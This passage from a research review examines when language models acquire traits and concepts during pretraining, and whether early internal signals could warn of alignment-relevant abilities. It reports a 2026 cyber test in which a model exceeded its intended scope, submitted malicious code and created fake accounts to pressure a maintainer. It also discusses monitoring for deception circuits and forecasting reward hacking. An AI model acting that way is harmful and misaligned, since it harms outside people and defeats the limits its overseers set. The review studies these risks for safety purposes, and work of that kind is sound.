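The researchers could extract working vectors after only 0.22 percent of pretraining, but the traits developed at different rates. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" vector had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because evil characters are common online and simple to portray, whereas humour takes more skill with language. This is a guess, since they did not measure how common either is in the training texts.

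The onsets also depend on how well the model writes. If its continuations are incoherent or don't fit the description, there is nothing to average, so a vector could exist well before this method can find it. The early "evil" vector might also capture the vocabulary of cruelty more than the idea of a cruel person, much as the first moral probes detected words like "betrayed". Researchers could check this by testing whether the early vector also makes Alex do harmful things that the model describes in mild words.

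The order may not hold for other models. The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, and its "humorous" vectors worked better than OLMo-3's. The first available Apertus checkpoint comes after 1.4 percent of pretraining, when all four vectors may already have formed, so the repeat study cannot establish which formed first.

Vectors from early in pretraining still worked on the finished OLMo-3 assistant, although later ones had stronger effects. In Apertus, however, "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The OLMo-3 result supports the view that pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters and that post-training mostly selects among them. Training OLMo-3 on example answers suppressed only impoliteness. The evil and sycophantic traits weakened later, when the developers trained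 the model on preferences between answers.

The vectors changed a good deal as training went on. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. The model's "evil" text also changed, describing more harm done for pleasure later in training. Even a single checkpoint had more than one "evil" direction. Vectors extracted from descriptions, dialogues and stories all made the model's text more evil, though their cosines with one another were below 0.5. The onset for "evil" is therefore the point when a vector first has this effect, and the model may later represent the trait quite differently.

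A persona vector for evil shows that the model can portray the trait and that steering the model along the vector brings it out. It does not show that the model itself is evil. At this stage the model is continuing a text about Alex, using the same kind of knowledge that a novelist uses to write a convincing villain.

No test of children is comparable. A toddler's joke takes very different skills from a witty paragraph about Alex, so it is weak evidence that the model's order reverses a child's, even though toddlers clown around long before they could invent a manipulative character. For a fairer comparison, psychologists could ask children of different ages to continue the same stories about a cruel Alex and a funny one, and score the results in the same way.

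## Whether the order can be used to anticipate alignment-relevant concepts

Developers would like to know in advance when a model in training will, for example, become able to keep track of what its users believe. If models learn concepts in a regular order, the history of earlier models could help them predict this. The argument has four steps:

1. Measure the order in which open models, whose checkpoints anyone can examine, acquire a set of concepts.
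2. Find precursors, which are abilities or internal structures that reliably appear before the concept of interest.
3. Watch for these precursors while training a new model.
4. Act before the concept appears, for example by changing the training data or adding safeguards.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes a similar plan for monitoring and intervening during training. The survey reports that no published system carries out the whole plan at scale.

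### From an order to a date

The order in which models acquire concepts does not show how much time will pass between one concept and the next. To predict when a concept will appear, a forecaster needs a measure of training progress that is comparable across models. Loss is a better measure than the number of training steps, because larger models often reach the same stage in fewer steps. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared checkpoints of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. At the same loss, models of different sizes got similar scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

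Snell and colleagues wanted to predict when models would start to beat chance at a task on which all the available models were still guessing. They described a model's score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss on ordinary text, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss below which the score starts to improve. A sets how fast it improves after that. A model that is still guessing shows only that it has not reached E yet. But fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of the task, makes the improvement start at a higher loss, and therefore in a weaker model. More examples shift the threshold further. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of the smallest model on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the curve

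E = k(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. They then followed the curve back to the few examples that fit in a prompt. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in units of the loss. In some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

For a model of fixed size, computation grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. The OLMo-2 models needed nearly 500 billion tokens or more to beat chance on false-belief tests, so in the best case this method could have predicted their success from checkpoints at about 125 billion tokens. But fine-tuning on badly chosen passages could simply teach a model to name the object's first location whenever the word "thinks" appears.

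This method predicts each ability from how readily weaker models learn it, so it does not need an order of acquisition. Barez and colleagues describe later forecasts that also do not use the order. In 2025, Jones and colleagues used the highest probability of a harmful response in a small sample of queries to predict how that maximum would rise with up to a thousand times as many queries. A 2026 study used signs such as a loss of variety in a model's answers to predict reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores in training while the real quality of its answers falls. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, the study's method would rank the first as riskier 82 percent of the time. Both forecasts are about what a model does, which matters more for safety than which concepts it has.

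### Precursors and components

A structure that appears before a concept may not be necessary for it, as in deep linear networks. Researchers can test whether the concept depends on the earlier structure by removing that structure. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on models that fill in missing words. These models developed attention patterns that followed the grammatical links between words, and their scores on a grammar test improved soon afterwards. Suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement.

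The obvious precursors of a complex ability are its components. Deceiving someone on purpose, for example, seems to require both tracking beliefs and planning. But in 22 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, models acquired a composite skill before at least one of its components. A monitor that started testing for the composite skill only after both components had appeared would start too late in those cases, which are 29 percent of the total. In 19 of the 22, one component did come first, so a monitor that responded to either component would be late in only 3 cases, or 4 percent. However, it would also raise more alarms long before the composite skill appeared, or when it never did. The other 54 cases include any in which the composite skill and its last component appeared at the same checkpoint, which leaves no time to act.

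A model can also acquire a dangerous ability without first acquiring a component that was expected to precede it, so developers who watch only for that component could miss the ability. The largest OLMo-2 model could often predict where someone would look for an object but never learned to report who had put it away. If a direct test of the dangerous ability exists, developers should therefore run it at every checkpoint, whether or not the expected precursors have appeared.

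### How much warning checkpoints give

Suppose developers save a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens, about the closest spacing in Liu and colleagues' study, and train on 100 billion tokens a day. The table shows how much time they would have before three of the changes that researchers have dated in OLMo models.

| Change | Training tokens | Time since training began | Earlier checkpoints, one every 20 billion tokens | Earlier checkpoints, one every 2 billion tokens |
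|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes can detect moral context | about 10 billion | 2.4 hours | 0 | 4 |
| The effect of the "evil" vector levels off | about 12 billion | 2.9 hours | 0 | 5 |
| Accuracy on false beliefs rises above chance | nearly 500 billion or more | about 5 days | 24 | about 240 |

With the wider spacing, the first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contains both the moral distinction and a fully effective "evil" vector, so the developers would know only that both had developed by then. With checkpoints every 2 billion tokens, they would see that probes can detect moral words about 8 billion tokens before they can detect moral context. But training on 8 billion tokens takes less than two hours, and the developers would probably need longer than that to decide what to do.

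If a precursor appears G tokens before a concept and checkpoints are S tokens apart, the warning may be as short as G − S tokens, less the time it takes to run the test. With a gap of 8 billion tokens and checkpoints every 2 billion, the warning before subtracting test time could be as short as 6 billion tokens, or about 86 minutes. With checkpoints every 20 billion tokens, there may be no warning.

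Developers have little need to forecast concepts that appear this early, because they can assume that any similar model has them after its first 20 billion tokens. To find out exactly when the concepts appear, they can repeat that part of the training with more frequent checkpoints, which takes about half a percent of the compute for a run of 3.9 trillion tokens.

There is more time for false beliefs, almost two days if a precursor appeared at 300 billion tokens. One candidate is the ability to report where an object started and ended up, which generally improved earlier in the largest OLMo-2 model. But any model that reads stories well has to learn this, so the ability may show only that the model could come to understand false beliefs, not that it is close to doing so.

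### Concepts a model uses and concepts it acts on

The table's date for moral context is when a probe could first detect the distinction. The model may have started using the distinction later, or not at all. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) studied the difference between information a probe can read and information the model uses, at eight checkpoints of each of seven small language models.

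The researchers split a layer's activity into components and gave each a weight between 0 and 1. They penalized large weights, so a component kept its weight only if it helped with a chosen goal, and then put the reduced activity back into the model. The median model kept 73 percent of the total weight when the goal was to reproduce the original activity, and 83 percent when the goal was to preserve what a trained readout, similar to a probe, could extract. But when the goal was to preserve the model's own predictions, it kept only 6.6 percent, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. Much of the information that can be read from a layer therefore seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

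The exact percentages depend on the penalty, which was the same for every goal. The components are mathematical patterns and may not match concepts that people have names for, such as harm. Despite the question in their title, Bernas and colleagues did not estimate when any concept comes into use. To find out when a model starts using moral context, researchers could remove the distinction between protective and humiliating lies from the model's activity at each checkpoint and see when this starts to change how it continues a story.

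Even a concept that shapes a model's answers may not guide its actions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

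Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. During the test it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other developers, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

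A direct question would have shown that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm. It may have failed to apply this knowledge during the task, or it may have applied it and attacked anyway. Either way, knowing when the model acquired the concept of harm would not have predicted the attack. Predicting a model's conduct requires tests in which causing harm would help it complete a task.

### Developmental interpretability as early warning

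Developmental interpretability is the study of how a model's internal mechanisms form during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* compares the study of finished models to an autopsy and argues that developers could prevent dangerous mechanisms if they saw them forming. For example, if researchers knew which circuit a model uses for deception, developers could watch for it and penalise its growth.

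The review also argues that safety training may be less stable than it looks. In experiments with artificial data, transformers first learned to solve a task from the examples in their input, and later replaced this method with answers stored in their weights. A model might similarly replace a general principle of harmlessness with a memorised list of things not to say. This is speculative, because the experiments did not involve safety training. A model that had made the switch could still pass tests that use familiar requests, so tracking its mechanisms might be the only way to detect the change.

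The clearest example of an internal early warning comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Barez and colleagues describe how these networks first memorise the training examples, while their accuracy on new examples stays near chance for a long time and then suddenly jumps. The circuit that produces the general solution grows gradually throughout, so a measure of its strength rises well before accuracy on new examples does.

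However, researchers could define that measure only after working out how the finished circuit performs addition. To watch for a deception circuit in the same way, they would first need a model that already had one, and the next model might deceive by a different mechanism.

Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective. Once researchers know when an ability appeared, they can search many internal measurements for one that changed earlier. If 100 measurements each jumped at a random time, and the ability appeared halfway through training, about 50 would have jumped first. A fairer test would use the ten training runs available for each of five Pythia sizes. Researchers could choose a precursor using five of the runs at each size, predict when the ability would appear in the other five, and count false alarms as well as successes.

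Monitoring also has practical problems. The review acknowledges that the most detailed analyses cover very small models, and that one leading method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts researchers try. Barez and colleagues add that a probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at others, and that an ability can persist while the parts of the model that produce it change. Penalizing one circuit might therefore only move the ability to another part of the model.

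Early warning looks more promising for fine-tuning, where a model that learns a narrow harmful task sometimes starts to misbehave in other ways. In a 2026 study that Barez and colleagues describe, internal features linked to character traits sometimes revealed this wider misbehaviour before behavioural tests did. Fine-tuning also starts from a trained model, so researchers can find the relevant features in advance.

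### When to introduce safety data

If developers did get a warning, they would still need a way to act on it. If it concerned dangerous specialist knowledge, they could remove the relevant texts from the training data. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had filtered out material related to biological hazards. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and later fine-tuning could not easily teach them it. Concepts such as harm and belief are harder to filter out because most writing about people involves them. A model also needs the concept of harm to recognise a harmful request.

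Developers might instead add helpful data at the right time. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The models received only safe text until the researchers added safety data, which consisted of harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers and examples of refusing harmful requests. The researchers added this data from the beginning of training, after 20 percent, after 60 percent, or never. In one version of the experiment, they also inserted a warning tag into harmful text.

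When the models generated text in the usual way, those that started on the safety data after 20 or 60 percent of training were the safest, and those that never received it were the least safe. After further training on mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training, starting at about 20 percent gave the best results. The researchers suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a general grasp of language and the world.

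But introducing the safety data early worked better with a generation method that uses the warning tags. The model drafts several continuations in parallel, and the method discards those to which the model assigns the highest probability of leading to a tag. Probes also separated safe from harmful text most clearly in models that had the safety data from the beginning, especially with the tags. Yet these models were not the safest with ordinary generation, so a clearer internal distinction did not guarantee safer behaviour.

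The models that started receiving safety data earlier also received more of it, since the first group had it for all 600 billion tokens and the 60 percent group for only the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so timing must matter too. Giving every model the same amount at different times would separate the two effects.

The start times are also too far apart to show whether safety data should come before a concept appears. Twenty percent of training is 120 billion tokens, about 12 times the point at which probes could detect moral context in OLMo-2 1B. To test the forecasting argument, researchers would have to compare starts at, say, 5 and 20 billion tokens. Such early differences could matter. Barez and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which poor-quality data caused permanent deficits in networks only when it came early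 in training.

### What children add to a forecast

Earlier models are a more natural guide to a new model than children are, because they learn from similar data by similar methods. The order in which children learn is therefore useful for forecasting only if it adds to what the order in earlier models predicts. Researchers could test this by predicting when a new family of models will acquire each concept, using when older families acquired it and how common it is in the training text. They could then check whether adding the age at which children acquire the concept improves the predictions. In the reverse direction, the order in which models learned words did not improve predictions of when children learn them, which is discouraging.

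Children might be a better guide to concepts that no earlier model has acquired, because forecasters would have no data on when models acquire them. But the theory-of-mind results are a reason for caution here too. GPT-5.1 did better on hidden emotions than on who knows what, although children understand who knows what earlier. If GPT-5.1 also learned about hidden emotions first, a developer who expected the children's order would have tested for the wrong concept first.

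Developmental psychology has contributed more to the tests themselves, such as the comparison between false and true beliefs. Without that comparison, a developer could have concluded much too early that OLMo-2 was tracking what people know.
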